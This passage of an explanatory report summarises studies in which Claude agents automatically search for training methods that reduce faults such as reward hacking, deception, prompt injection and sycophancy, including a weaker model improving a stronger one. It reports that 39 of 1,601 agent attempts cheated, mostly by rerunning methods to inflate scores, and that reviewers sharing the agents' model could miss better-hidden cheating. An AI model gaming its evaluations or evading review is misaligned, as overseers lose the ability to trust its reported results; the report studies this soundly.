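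The agents were far more capable than either of the models they experimented on, so this wasn't a weak model researching how to align a strong one. People chose the problem, the data and how to measure success. Giving each agent a different broad direction also worked better than letting them all choose freely.

### Repairing known alignment failures

Anthropic researchers have also used agents to repair specific faults. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced problems such as sycophancy and political bias by fine-tuning models with little human involvement.

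*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger study. For each of ten faults, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours searching for a training method. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents weren't allowed to use test questions or to train the model on answers from themselves or any stronger model. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

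Chen and colleagues measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed on three to five tests, then took the geometric mean as its score. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scores zero, not the 53% that an ordinary average would give. The table shows the best result for each fault and the larger model on which the researchers then repeated the method.

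| Fault | Gap closed | Model size | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 2B | 4B |
| Deception | 82% | 2B | 9B |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 2B | 4B |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 3.8B | 7B |
| Social bias | 60% | 7B | 14B |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 3.8B | 14B |
| Power seeking | 41% | 3B | 14B |
| Hallucination | 40% | 3B | 8B |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 7B | 14B |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 2B | 4B |

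For all ten faults, the best method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for the larger models worked there too. This suggests that developers could work out a training method on a small model, then apply it to a larger one, which would learn from its own data instead of the small model's labels.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers also proposed methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't help. Specific ideas had also worked badly in the earlier study, where the assigned directions that helped were deliberately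 vague.

Separate copies of Opus 4.8 checked the agents' code before each run, and a later review of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. Most of these repeated an existing method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from these 39 attempts. But the agents and their reviewers were the same model, so they could share blind spots. Chen and colleagues also warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might cheat more successfully.

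### A weaker Claude model aligning a stronger one

In most of this study, a strong model repaired weaker ones. Chen and colleagues also tried the reverse, which comes closest to a step in the proposal, by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and the early Opus scores 158. Anthropic also reports in its system card for Sonnet 5 that the model trails the Opus class in almost all cases.

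Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 sets of data in around 60 hours, and an automated audit tested the resulting model for all ten faults in conversation. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

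This is an impressive result for so little data, but the task was easier than aligning a new base model. The early Opus had already received some training on alignment-related data. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the same audit that produced the final score, whereas Anthropic's full training has to cover much more than ten faults. Chen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't apply directly to overall alignment. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

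Sonnet 5 searched for data that improved the audit's score, while people decided which faults counted and which side effects were unacceptable. Its own judgements weren't the main training signal, so it wasn't a teacher in the sense used for a chain. The experiment also covers only one handover, between two models of similar ability.

Chen and colleagues point out a problem that would grow over several handovers from one model to the next. A fault may be too rare or minor in a weaker model for anyone to build a test for it, then become dangerous in a stronger successor. Agents that work by improving test scores would have no test for that fault. Serious faults may also appear only during tasks that last for days. Agents could then try far fewer repairs, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

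### What companies disclose

System cards give much less detail than these papers. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists synthetic data generated by other models among the training data for Claude Opus 4.7, but doesn't name those models. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside review of Anthropic's training-data summaries, gives the summaries a C for transparency and notes that they don't name these models either.

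Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the models that wrote the data were smaller, older or more capable than the models they helped train, or whether the data affected values or only skills. A company could be using part of a chain without having published it. To find out, we would need to know which model produced each kind of alignment data, how large it was, and how much of the final model's behaviour came from other training.
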